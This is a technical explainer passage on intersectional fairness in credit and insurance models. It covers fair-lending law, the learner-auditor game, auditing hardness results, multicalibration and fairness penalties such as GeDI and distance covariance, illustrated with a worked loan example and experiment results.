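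Lenders used to have more room to consider these characteristics in special purpose programmes, which serve people who might otherwise struggle to get credit. A rule that took effect in July 2026 prohibits for-profit lenders from using some of them to define who qualifies, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule also largely ends liability under the Act for neutral policies with unequal effects. Two organisations challenged the rule in court in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), so the law may change.

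The clearest example in the European Union is insurance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that insurers' use of sex as a risk factor must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals. The directive originally let member states make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The EU's Court of Justice declared this exception invalid from 21 December 2012, according to New Law Journal's law report *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). An insurer therefore can't defend separate prices for men and women by showing that the prices are statistically accurate.

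These restrictions affect the two versions of GroupFair differently. The plug-in version needs to know each applicant's group to choose a threshold. The retraining version can use race and gender to set the training weights but leave them out of the classifier's features, though this probably makes the classifier less accurate. It is less clear whether using race in training counts as considering it in "any aspect of a credit transaction".

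When the classifier has no access to the sensitive attributes, the best rule replaces group membership with the probability of membership given the person's other features, as Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. Suppose an applicant's features imply a 60% chance of being a Black woman and a 40% chance of being a white man. With the cost adjustments in the earlier table, the average adjustment is 0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.10 = −0.11, and the threshold is 44.5%. The lender never asks for the applicant's race, but it infers race from details such as a postcode and uses that inference to adjust the decision. A court might well treat this as considering race.

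## How can a model be trained against more groups than anyone can list?

The methods described so far keep a separate value for every group, such as a training weight, a dual weight or a threshold, which soon becomes impractical. Němeček and colleagues use Californian data on public health insurance with 12 protected attributes, which give 56,008,799 partial combinations. The reductions method would need two dual weights for each one. Numerical attributes such as income make the list longer still, because a group's lower limit could be any income.

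In Kearns and colleagues' method, the designer chooses a type of rule for defining groups instead of listing them, and an auditor searches for the rule of that type that picks out the group with the largest fairness violation. One type is the conjunction, such as "Black and female and over 60". Another is the linear threshold, which gives each protected attribute a coefficient and groups everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. Linear thresholds include every conjunction and can also handle numerical attributes.

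When each group's violation is weighted by the group's size, the number of people needed in the data to check all the conjunctions grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. The hard part is finding the worst group in a reasonable time.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

If a lender treats a group differently from other people, knowing who belongs to the group helps predict the lender's decisions. An auditor can therefore look for unfairness by trying to predict the decisions from protected attributes alone. The table below shows the results of applying some simple rules to the original loan data.

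| Rule for guessing the lender's decisions | Correct guesses out of 1,000 | Group singled out | Size-weighted violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 500 | None | – |
| Accept women, refuse men | 500 | Women | 0 |
| Accept everyone except Black women | 540 | Black women | 0.02 |
| Accept only Black men | 540 | Black men | 0.02 |
| Accept only white women and Black men | 580 | White women and Black men | 0.04 |

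The rule "accept everyone except Black women" correctly predicts the lender's refusal of 70 Black women and its acceptance of 470 other people. That makes it right about 54% of the decisions, compared with 50% for a constant guess. When the overall acceptance rate is 50%, a rule's gain in accuracy over a constant guess is always twice the size-weighted violation, so the rule that predicts best also identifies the group with the largest size-weighted violation.

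The last row shows that what an auditor finds depends on the type of rule it uses. No conjunction or linear threshold can select white women and Black men without also selecting others. If a linear threshold puts both groups above the cut-off, it must also put Black women, white men or both above it. An auditor limited to these rules would report a violation of 0.02 and miss the one of 0.04.

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when the acceptance rate is far from 50%. If a lender accepts 90% of applicants, "accept everyone" is right 90% of the time, and a rule that predicts refusal for a group with a 60% acceptance rate is less accurate. The auditor therefore uses cost-sensitive classification. The cost of putting a person in the suspect group is the lender's decision (1 or 0) minus the overall acceptance rate. In the loan table this is +0.5 for an accepted applicant and −0.5 for a refused one,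 so the total for Black women is 30 × 0.5 − 70 × 0.5 = −20. Dividing by 1,000 gives −0.02, which is the negative of their violation. The group with the lowest total has the largest shortfall, and a second search with the signs reversed finds the largest excess. For false-positive rates, people with a positive label have a cost of zero, and the overall false-positive rate replaces the overall acceptance rate.

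This auditor needs people's protected attributes, the decisions and, to audit false-positive rates, the labels. It doesn't need the other features, so an outside body could audit a credit-scoring company without seeing its proprietary data.

### Why no auditor is both fast and reliable in every case

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. If some rule of the chosen type predicts the decisions with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, a weak agnostic learner must find a rule of that type with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the data perfectly. For classifiers that accept half of all people, a program that can do either task can do the other, although the violation it finds may be about half as large.

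Researchers already knew that weak agnostic learning is hard. Under standard assumptions, for some populations no program can reliably audit conjunctions or linear thresholds in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kearns and colleagues stress that this is a worst case. Programs such as logistic regression often learn useful rules from real data even though no theorem guarantees it. The equivalence also holds for each population separately, so a program that learns well on a lender's data will also audit that data well.

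*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that auditing linear thresholds is hard even when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so the hard cases aren't all contrived. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend the result to groups that each contain exactly half the population, so the difficulty doesn't come from tiny groups. Assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard, they prove that no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee to find a violation even 1/*p* times as large as the largest one, where *p* is any fixed power of the number of attributes.

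These results describe what happens as the number of attributes grows. A lender with two or three attributes can check every combination, but with dozens, an auditor may find no unfairly treated group even though one exists.

### The game between learner and auditor

Training uses the same kind of game as the reductions method, with one important difference. There, the auditor keeps a dual weight for every constraint. Here, it names a single group in each round, says whether that group has too many or too few acceptances, and places its whole budget C on that constraint. If no group exceeds the limit γ, it places nothing. The payoff is

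error rate + C × (size-weighted violation of the named group − γ)

The learner again minimises the payoff and the auditor maximises it. With C = 10 and γ = 0.005, an auditor that names Black women in the loan table adds 10 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 0.15 to the payoff, the same amount as 150 extra mistakes among the 1,000 applicants would add.

Kearns and colleagues set out the game for false-positive rates, but it works the same way for demographic parity. To respond to a dual weight λ on "too few acceptances" for a group g, the learner changes the cost of accepting each person by

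λ × (P(g) − 1) for members of the group

λ × P(g) for everyone else

For Black women, who are a tenth of applicants, accepting a member lowers the loss by 0.9λ and accepting anyone else raises it by 0.1λ. The learner adds these changes to the ordinary loss from mistakes and trains on the resulting weighted examples.

Small groups cause less instability in this game than in the reductions method. With a dual weight of 0.05, the reductions method gave a bonus of 0.45 for each Black woman and 4.95 for each member of a 1% group, while this game gives only 0.045 and 0.0495. The drawback is that the auditor will seldom select a 1% group.

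### A provable version and a practical one

Kearns and colleagues give two ways to play the game. The one with the stronger guarantee relies on regret, the difference between a player's total result and what the best single choice would have achieved in hindsight. If both players' average regret is small, the averages of their choices are close to an equilibrium.

A learner that always picks the best classifier for the accumulated costs may have high regret, because a slight change in the costs can make it jump to a very different classifier. The provable version therefore adds random noise to the costs before training, a technique called Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round the learner trains many classifiers with fresh noise, and the auditor responds to their mixture. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ after

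T = 4 √n ln(2/δ) / ν⁴

rounds, where n is the number of training examples and ν is the permitted distance from equilibrium. For n = 2,000 and ν = δ = 0.05, this is about 106 million rounds, each with many classifiers to train.

Even then, the guarantee would be of little use to the lender. The method sets C to 1/ν, or 20, and the violation may exceed γ by up to (1 + 2ν)/C, which is 0.055. The unfair classifier in the loan table has a violation of 0.02, so it would already pass. Reducing ν to 0.005 lowers the allowed excess to about 0.005 but multiplies the number of rounds by 10,000, to about a trillion.

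For their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used a simpler procedure called fictitious play. Each player responds to the average of everything the other has done so far:

1. The learner averages the auditor's dual weights from all earlier rounds and trains one classifier against them.
2. The auditor takes the mixture of all earlier classifiers, with equal probabilities, and searches for the group with the largest violation.
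3. If the violation is above γ, the auditor places C on that group for this round. Otherwise it places nothing.
4. Both players add their choices to the record and start another round.

The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers trained in all the rounds. Each round of fictitious play needs only one training run for the learner and one search for the auditor, or two searches if the auditor checks both directions separately. Fictitious play is guaranteed to reach equilibrium only in the limit, and only if both players find their true best responses.

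In the loan example, all four intersections have the same violation at the start, so suppose the auditor names Black women. It named nobody in the opening round, so the group's average dual weight over the two rounds is 5. This lowers the learner's loss for accepting a Black woman by 4.5 and raises its loss for accepting anyone else by 0.5. The learner accepts all 100 Black women, and accepts other people only if their chance of a positive label is above 75%. This overshoots badly, and the auditor will soon flag the opposite unfairness. But the swings shrink as the average covers more rounds. After 1,000 rounds, naming a group once more changes its average dual weight by only about 0.01.

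A group's average dual weight depends on how often the auditor names it. To lower the threshold for Black women from 50% to 30%, as reweighing did, the learner needs an average dual weight of about 0.44. With a budget of 10, the auditor would have to name Black women in about 4% of rounds to produce that weight. The players need only a record of the groups the auditor has named, not a list of every possible group.

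### What the experiments found

Kearns and colleagues first tried fictitious play on the Communities and Crime data, to predict which communities have a high rate of violent crime. The learner and the auditor both used linear rules. Each rule used two linear regressions to estimate the costs of predicting 0 and 1, then made the prediction with the lower estimated cost. The learner used all 122 features, and the auditor used 18 of them, mostly statistics about race. For most values of γ, the error and the violation had roughly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Neural networks could also play both roles, as in adversarial debiasing.

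In their follow-up, Kearns and colleagues used four datasets and aimed for equal false-positive rates. For comparison, they ran a version of the reductions method that constrained only groups defined by a single attribute.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Did the game settle? | Was marginal fairness enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | 18 | Yes | No |
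| Law school | 2,053 students | 4 | Yes | Nearly |
| Adult | 2,021 people | 3 | Not after about 180,000 rounds | No |
| Student performance | 396 students | 5 | Less clearly | No |

On Communities and Crime, the largest violation fell from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group whose members with negative labels make up 10% of the population, this is a drop in the gap in false-positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5. Always predicting low crime gives an error rate of 30%, so the fairer classifier was still useful. On the student data, the game removed the measured violation and raised the error rate by about two percentage points. The marginal method got the violation no lower than 0.002 and raised the error rate by more than three points.

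Law school was the only dataset on which marginal fairness also brought the finer groups close to fairness. Adult has even fewer protected attributes, yet its marginal classifiers remained clearly unfair to some groups. A designer therefore can't assume that gerrymandering is rare just because there are only three or four attributes.

The Adult results were also far from what the theory predicts. The error rate kept oscillating, and a stricter γ did not reliably produce a fairer or less accurate classifier. Kearns and colleagues suggest using the game as a search tool in such cases. They collected the error and violation from every round and every value of γ, and kept the combinations that no other combination beat on both. A few times, the marginal method produced a better combination than the game, which couldn't happen if both programs found their true best responses.

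Three limitations make it risky to generalise too far from these experiments. Every classifier was linear. All the results come from the training data, so they cannot reveal fairness overfitting, a serious concern when the auditor can choose among so many groups. In Communities and Crime, the groups are sets of communities, so equal false-positive rates for places with many and few Black residents do not mean equal treatment of the residents themselves.

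### How much does a heuristic auditor miss?

An auditor that isn't guaranteed to find the largest fairness violation can still prove that a classifier is unfair by naming a group whose treatment violates the fairness criterion. It can't prove that the classifier is fair, because the violation it reports is only a lower bound on the largest one.

Kearns and colleagues checked this on Communities and Crime by protecting only two attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. With so few attributes, they could test 400 linear groups one by one in every round. The ordinary classifier's largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the groups had violations above 0.02. The classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many white and few Black residents. This pattern had reversed by the seventh round and reversed again by the thirteenth. After 1,301 rounds, every group's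 violation was below 0.0028. The usual auditor had therefore missed nothing important, but searching over two attributes is easier than searching over 18.

Němeček and colleagues ran a harder test with mixed-integer optimisation, which handles problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. To find the worst conjunction, they give each attribute value a variable that is 1 if the value helps define the group and 0 otherwise. A solver then rules out large sets of combinations at a time, and if it finishes, it has proved no other group has a larger violation. They used Californian census data with between 4 and 12 protected attributes, and audited the true labels as if they were decisions.

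For linear groups, the solver consistently found notably larger violations than GerryFair, the software of Kearns and colleagues. It usually did so on the full datasets too, the largest of which has 378,817 people. GerryFair might therefore certify a classifier as fair when there is a group with an excessive violation. The solver had up to 10,000 seconds for each search on samples of 50,000 people, and did not always finish when searching for linear groups. Searching for conjunctions was much easier and gave the same results after 10 minutes.

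Conjunctions are also easier to understand than linear groups. In data on travel time to work, the worst conjunction was "white women". The worst linear group the solver found was defined by an inequality with 18 coefficients, and a designer could hardly tell from it who belonged to the group.

### Training with exact search

The solver can also train the classifier. It searches for the most accurate linear rule. Each time it finds a candidate, a second search looks for a group whose violation exceeds γ. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that group, discards the candidate and continues. This resembles the game between learner and auditor, but the constraints are strict limits instead of penalties, and the result is one deterministic classifier.

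The solver needed constraints for very few groups. On the insurance data, which has 56 million conjunctions, it added constraints for about 10 on average. Across all the datasets and both types of group, it never needed more than 47. Once a classifier is fair to the worst-treated groups, the rest are usually within the limit too.

Němeček and colleagues trained on 10,000 people and tested on another 10,000, setting the limit γ to 0.01 on four datasets and 0.005 on the fifth. They gave the solver four hours. The classifiers met the limit almost exactly on the training data, with a modest loss of accuracy. On the test data, the violation was often slightly above the limit but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. GerryFair sometimes took nearly twice as long, and on the insurance data it was less accurate and exceeded the limit even in training.

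These guarantees depend on the search for violations, which was limited to five minutes per candidate. In separate tests on larger samples, five minutes was sometimes too short to find the worst conjunction. Exact training is also limited to small models. When Němeček and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a set of three rules, the solver sometimes had difficulty finding any accurate model in time. The search for unfair groups scales better, so a designer could combine it with a different training method.

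### Correcting predictions group by group

Another approach corrects a trained model's predicted probabilities without retraining it. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match actual outcomes, so that 60% of applicants given a 60% chance of repaying do repay. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, a stronger condition that requires calibration within every group in a family, including overlapping groups. Multiaccuracy is weaker and requires only that each group's average predicted probability match its average outcome.

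Suppose 50 applicants have a score of 60% and 30 of them repay. The scores look correct. But 10 of the 50 are Black women, of whom 9 repay, while only 21 of the other 40 do. A threshold of 70% would refuse all 50, including a group that nearly always repays. The algorithm corrects such errors in five steps:

1. It divides the scores into ranges, such as 55% to 65%.
2. It searches for a group and a range in which the average score differs from the repayment rate by more than a set tolerance.
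3. It shifts the scores of those people by the difference. Here the Black women's scores rise from 60% to 90%.
4. It repeats the search, because people whose scores have changed may upset the calibration of another range.
5. It saves the corrections in order, so that the lender can apply them to new applicants. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes this step, which the original pseudocode leaves out.

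The process has to end because every correction makes the scores more accurate. Shifting 10 people's scores by 0.3 reduces the total squared error by 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. With 1,000 applicants, the total starts at no more than 1,000, so at most 1,111 corrections of that size are possible. The tolerance and a minimum group size rule out an endless series of tiny corrections.

When there are too many groups to list, the search in the second step is also a weak agnostic learning problem, so the hardness results still apply. Multicalibration differs from the game between learner and auditor in its goal, which is to make scores accurate for each group rather than to equalise acceptance rates. If the labels are the past decisions in the loan table, accurate scores for Black women average 30%, and the lender will probably repeat the old pattern. The method suits a designer who trusts the labels but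 worries that the model fits some groups poorly.

A designer can also use corrected scores as a first step towards another criterion. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn scores into fair decisions when groups intersect. If the scores are the true probabilities, the result is the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint. This could help GroupFair's plug-in version, whose weakness is that it relies on good estimates of those probabilities.

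### Does multicalibration help in practice?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets. They defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. The table below gives results for survey data on medical visits. The last column shows isotonic regression, an older method that fits one rising curve to everybody's scores and ignores groups.

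| Model | No correction | Original multicalibration | Newer multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither algorithm significantly improved the neural network or logistic regression, which were already fairly well calibrated. Multicalibration helped the two models with poor scores, though isotonic regression did almost as well for naive Bayes. The pattern was similar on most of the tabular data, but multicalibration noticeably improved even the neural network on mortgage applications.

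The original algorithm gave identical results with every model, presumably because its best setting used nearly all the data for corrections and hardly any for the model. Its accuracy was 83.5% each time, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network and about 83% for always predicting the more common outcome. A predictor can therefore have a low calibration error and still give the user very little information.

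Multicalibration did better on images and text, where there was more data. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that examined images of tissue. In a test on toxic comments it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying the simpler methods too, since they need no tuning and take far less computing time.

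All these tests used groups that somebody had listed. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project, describes a method that needs only a list of protected features. The method trains a series of decision trees to predict the current model's errors from a person's features and existing score. The trees' branches pick out combinations of group and score where the model is wrong, and training stops when further rounds no longer improve the model on held-out data.

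On 11 datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error across a very large collection of groups by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. This comparison favours MCGrad because the original algorithm corrects only the groups it is given, which were a small fraction of those tested. On the listed groups alone, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%, while another method that used the list reduced it by 51%.

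The amount of data again made a large difference. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, but by only 4% on one of 30,000 and 3% on one of 11,000. Part of this difference may come from how the error is measured, which is by dividing each group's calibration gap by the variation expected by chance. With millions of records, that variation is small, so even a slight gap gives a high value and leaves more for a method to remove.

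Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. Live tests on 27 of them compared it with Platt scaling, which fits a single curve to everyone's scores, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24. The tests measured how well the models predicted outcomes overall, so they don't show how much any protected group gained.

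## How is intersectional unfairness written into a loss function?

A designer who trains a neural network can make unfairness part of the loss. The extra term is a regulariser, a penalty that grows with unfairness:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness

The prediction loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. The designer sets how much weight training gives to fairness by choosing λ, a number of zero or more. Training ignores fairness if λ is zero, and may produce a useless model that gives everyone the same prediction if λ is very large. Training produces a single model instead of a mixture. It requires everyone's protected attributes, but the finished model can make predictions without them.

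A penalty can reduce only the unfairness that it measures. Suppose the lender penalises the mean squared gap between each group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. In the loan table, the gaps for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants are all zero, so a penalty calculated for race and gender separately is also zero. Calculated over the four intersections of race and gender, the penalty is (0.05² + 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.20²) / 4, or about 0.021.

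### Scores instead of decisions

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. As with FairGrad, this requires a smooth measure, because a tiny change to the model usually alters no decisions and so leaves acceptance rates the same. Penalties therefore replace a group's acceptance rate with its average score, where the score is the model's estimate of the probability of a positive label.

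If the average scores match the rates in the loan table, raising one Black woman's score by 0.01 lowers the penalty by about 0.00001. Raising a white man's score by the same amount has a sixteenth of the effect, because his group's gap is a quarter as large and his group is four times the size. The penalty therefore works like a set of training weights that change with the gaps.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions. In the credit-history example, a model could give a score of 1 to the 32 Black women with a long history and 0.26 to the 68 with a short one. Their average score is about 0.5, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts only 32% of them. The lender could instead accept each applicant with a probability equal to her score, but the classifier would then be randomised.

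Benger and Ligett (2026) note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that using one threshold for everyone generally violates group fairness. A single threshold does preserve demographic parity or equalised odds if the scores already satisfy that criterion. For demographic parity, the whole distribution of scores must be the same in every group, not only the average.

### Penalising the largest ratio between groups

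The regulariser of Foulds and colleagues lists the intersectional groups and penalises epsilon, the logarithm of the largest ratio between their outcome probabilities:

penalty = max(0, ε − ε₁)

The designer sets the target ε₁, and the penalty is zero once epsilon falls below it. To make epsilon change smoothly, Foulds and colleagues estimate each group's acceptance rate with the same α formula as before, but replace the number of acceptances with the sum of the group's scores.

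With α = 1 and the averages in the loan table, the estimated rates are 31/102 for Black women and 71/102 for Black men, so epsilon is 0.83. At these values the penalty affects only those two groups, because white men and white women have neither the highest nor the lowest rate.

Foulds and colleagues trained small networks for 500 steps and left the penalty out for the first 50, because this helped training converge. They used race and gender as protected attributes on COMPAS, and added nationality on Adult. The table compares epsilon measured from scores, which the penalty targets, with epsilon measured from the resulting decisions.

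| Dataset | Target ε₁ | Epsilon from scores | Epsilon from decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No penalty | 1.65 | 2.12 | 83.9% |
| Adult | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1.68 | 82.3% |
| Adult | 0 | 0.43 | 1.60 | 81.1% |
| COMPAS | No penalty | 0.77 | 0.90 | 70.0% |
| COMPAS | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 68.4% |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 68.6% |

Foulds and colleagues report that their conclusions were similar with either measurement, but the two measurements differ greatly on Adult. With a target of zero, epsilon fell by 74% when measured from scores and by only 24% when measured from decisions. An epsilon of 1.60 means one group still received some outcome about five times as often as another. Performance on Adult also fell more than the change in accuracy suggests. The F1 score, which reflects how well the network identifies high earners, fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

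A designer who considers the gaps in the labels legitimate can set ε₁ to the epsilon of the data. The penalty then applies only if the model is more unfair than its training labels. This brought the model's epsilon below that of the data on COMPAS, but on Adult it only reduced the model's excess over the data from 0.27 to 0.25.

One weakness of penalising only the largest ratio is that the groups at the extremes can change from one step to the next, and with them the direction of training. A smoother alternative is the log-sum-exp function:

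smooth maximum = (1/t) × log(sum over groups of exp(t × gap))

A larger t gives more weight to the worst-off groups. With t = 10 and the absolute gaps in the loan table, each Black group accounts for about 41% of the penalty's influence on training and each white group for about 9%. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses this function to penalise violations of equalised odds in one objective, instead of setting separate constraints for each attribute.

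Both penalties need a rate for every group, so they have the usual problems of heavy computation and tiny groups, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*.

### Penalising any dependence on the attributes

A penalty can avoid listing groups by measuring how strongly the predictions depend on the protected attributes. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses distance covariance, which is zero only if two variables are independent. Ordinary covariance can miss some dependence because it captures only straight-line relationships.

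Distance covariance compares people in pairs. If pairs with similar attributes also tend to have similar predictions, the predictions depend on the attributes. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every pair of people, the program computes the distance between their predictions and the distance between their attributes.
2. It converts each distance into a closeness score U, which is positive if the pair is closer than would be typical for those two people. The score is approximately the first person's average distance from everyone, plus the second person's average distance, minus the distance between the two, minus the average distance over all pairs.
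3. It multiplies each pair's two closeness scores and averages the products.

For n people, predictions ŷ and attributes s, the formula is

dCov²(ŷ, s) = 1 / (n(n − 3)) × sum over i and j of U_ŷ(i, j) × U_s(i, j)

Lee and colleagues extend this to several attributes in two ways. The concatenated version joins all the attributes into one vector for each person and measures ordinary distances between the vectors:

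CCdCov = dCov²(ŷ, (s₁, …, s_d))

In the loan table, with each attribute coded as 0 or 1, the distance between two people is 0 if they share race and gender, 1 if they differ in one, and √2 if they differ in both. If the predictions are the lender's decisions, their distance covariance is zero with race alone and with gender alone, but about 0.0019 with the two together.

The joint version measures every kind of dependence among the predictions and the attributes:

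JdCov² = sum of dCov²(ŷ, s_k) + sum of dCov²(s_k, s_l) + ζ

The first sum covers each attribute and the second each pair of attributes. With two attributes, ζ is the average of the product of three closeness scores, one for the predictions and one for each attribute. In the loan table, ζ is about 0.0032 and both sums are zero.

When the attributes are related to each other, as age and ethnicity are in COMPAS, part of the joint version's penalty reflects relationships that no change in the predictions can remove. Lee and colleagues warn that training may become unstable as λ grows and that adding attributes makes this worse. The concatenated version avoids the problem because it is zero whenever the predictions are independent of all the attributes together.

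Computing either penalty for n people takes time proportional to n², because it uses the distance between every pair. Each table of distances has a million entries for 1,000 applicants and ten billion for 100,000. An earlier method based on a cross-covariance operator takes time proportional to n³.

Lee and colleagues tested both versions with neural networks. On COMPAS, they predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, with gender, ethnicity and age as protected attributes. On 100,000 motor insurance policies, they predicted the number of claims, with gender and region (ten regions) as protected attributes. The table shows how much of the variation in predictions lay between the intersectional groups. The last column gives accuracy for COMPAS and deviance, a measure of prediction error, for insurance.

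| Dataset | Penalty | λ | Variation between groups | Accuracy or deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 0 | 25.0% | 66.3% |
| COMPAS | Concatenated | 25 | 9.1% | 63.2% |
| COMPAS | Joint | 10 | 10.5% | 64.6% |
| Insurance | None | 0 | 8.1% | 0.545 |
| Insurance | Concatenated | 40 | 0.6% | 0.549 |
| Insurance | Joint | 30 | 0.6% | 0.554 |

The insurance model lost little accuracy, with deviance rising by 0.8% under the concatenated penalty. It did not use gender or region as inputs, so a European insurer that is barred from setting prices by sex could train this way if its training data includes customers' sex. Lee and colleagues caution that the penalty may bias the predicted total number of claims, and recommend rescaling the predictions to match the observed total.

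The method removed unfairness less completely on COMPAS. Statistical tests still showed that the predictions depended on the protected attributes, which Lee and colleagues expected because they had chosen a mild λ. Disparities also remained among the youngest and oldest defendants in some groups. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues duplicated training examples until every combination of age, gender and ethnicity in the data had at least 30. Predictions became more even, but less accurate than with a much larger λ.

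At the same level of fairness, the joint penalty was more accurate on COMPAS when λ was small, and the concatenated penalty was more accurate on the insurance dataset. On COMPAS, the joint penalty stopped improving fairness once λ passed about 40.

### Learning which combination matters

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*, train a second network to find the combination of attributes most strongly related to the predictions. This network acts as an auditor, much as in adversarial debiasing. It receives only a person's protected attributes X and produces a single number f(X). The measure, an intersectional version of Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), is

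GeDI = maximum over f of cov(f(X), ŷ) / σ(f(X))

Here cov is the covariance with the predictions and σ is the standard deviation, which stops the network from raising the result just by outputting larger numbers.

When there are only a few distinct groups, we can calculate the maximum without training a network. The best f assigns each person the gap between their group's rate and the overall rate, so GeDI is the square root of the sum of share × gap² over the groups. In the loan table this is √(0.4 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.20² + 0.1 × 0.20²) = 0.10. With only race or only gender as input to the auditor network, the result is zero.

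This formula also shows how GeDI treats small groups. The table below uses two lenders from the discussion of fairness measures. The first accepts 10% of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and accepts 50% of everyone else. The second accepts 45% of one half of the population and 55% of the other half.

| Penalty | Lender unfair to the 1% group | Lender with a gap between halves |
|---|---|---|
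| Epsilon | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Distance covariance | 0.00006 | 0.0025 |
| GeDI | 0.040 | 0.050 |

Distance covariance almost ignores the 1% group, because for yes-or-no decisions it depends on the square of a group's share times its gap. Its value is about 40 times as large for the other lender. GeDI discounts small groups much less, because a group's contribution depends on its gap multiplied by the square root of its share. This matches the rate at which statistical evidence weakens as a group shrinks, but it assumes that the auditor network can pick out the small group.

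Giuliani and Lombardi set a maximum for GeDI, written τ, and adjust λ automatically. Each round has three parts:

1. The auditor network, which starts from its state in the previous round, trains for 50 steps to find the strongest relationship with the current predictions.
2. The main network takes one step to reduce its prediction loss plus λ × max(0, GeDI − τ).
3. If GeDI is still above τ, λ rises by an amount that depends on the excess.

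Because λ never falls, the final model can be fairer than the designer asked for, at an unnecessary cost in accuracy.

In their first experiment, Giuliani and Lombardi compared this penalty with one that audits each attribute separately. The target for each penalty was to reduce its own measure to 20% of its value in the original data. On held-out data from Adult, the intersectional penalty reduced intersectional GeDI to 25%, and the separate penalty reduced it to 38% with a slightly lower prediction loss. The intersectional penalty was also about four times as fast, since it trains one auditor network instead of one for each attribute. On records of 649 students, the intersectional penalty reduced GeDI to 11% in training but only to 65% on held-out data, which shows clear fairness overfitting.

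The second experiment compared penalties on GeDI, epsilon and the size-weighted violation. The target for each penalty was to reduce its own measure to 20% of the original value. The table shows results on held-out data, with all three measures as percentages of their original values.

| Dataset | Penalty on | GeDI | Epsilon | Size-weighted violation | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Nothing | 100% | 102% | 100% | 0.611 |
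| COMPAS | GeDI | 23% | 34% | 20% | 0.620 |
| COMPAS | Epsilon | 79% | 50% | 82% | 0.609 |
| COMPAS | Size-weighted violation | 37% | 70% | 22% | 0.619 |
| Adult | Nothing | 100% | 116% | 100% | 0.104 |
| Adult | GeDI | 19% | 26% | 18% | 0.109 |
| Adult | Epsilon | 41% | 34% | 42% | 0.106 |
| Adult | Size-weighted violation | 31% | 48% | 17% | 0.109 |

The GeDI penalty gave a lower epsilon on new data than the penalty on epsilon itself. On COMPAS, the epsilon penalty met its 20% target in training but reached only 50% on held-out data, probably because it depends heavily on the two most extreme groups. On Adult, GeDI added almost three times as much prediction loss as the epsilon penalty, though Giuliani and Lombardi describe GeDI's extra loss as negligible. A 20% target may be stricter for GeDI, so these results do not show which penalty is fairer at the same accuracy. Training on Adult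 also took more than twice as long with GeDI as with either alternative.

### Which penalties can handle age?

These penalties compute epsilon and the size-weighted violation over separate groups, so a designer must first divide age into ranges. Giuliani and Lombardi warn that results are sensitive to where the boundaries fall, and that someone could choose boundaries to hide unfairness.

Distance covariance and GeDI can use age directly. Distance covariance treats people aged 30 and 31 as close together, but it depends on how age is scaled. Lee and colleagues rescaled age so that the range from 18 to 96 had a length of 1. A 20-year age difference then counts as 0.26, while the difference between a man and a woman counts as 1. A designer who cares equally about both differences would have to change the scale.

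GeDI's auditor network learns how predictions vary with age and with combinations such as age and gender. When there are few people of a particular age, it can also use data from similar people, but this smoothing can hide a problem confined to a narrow age range.

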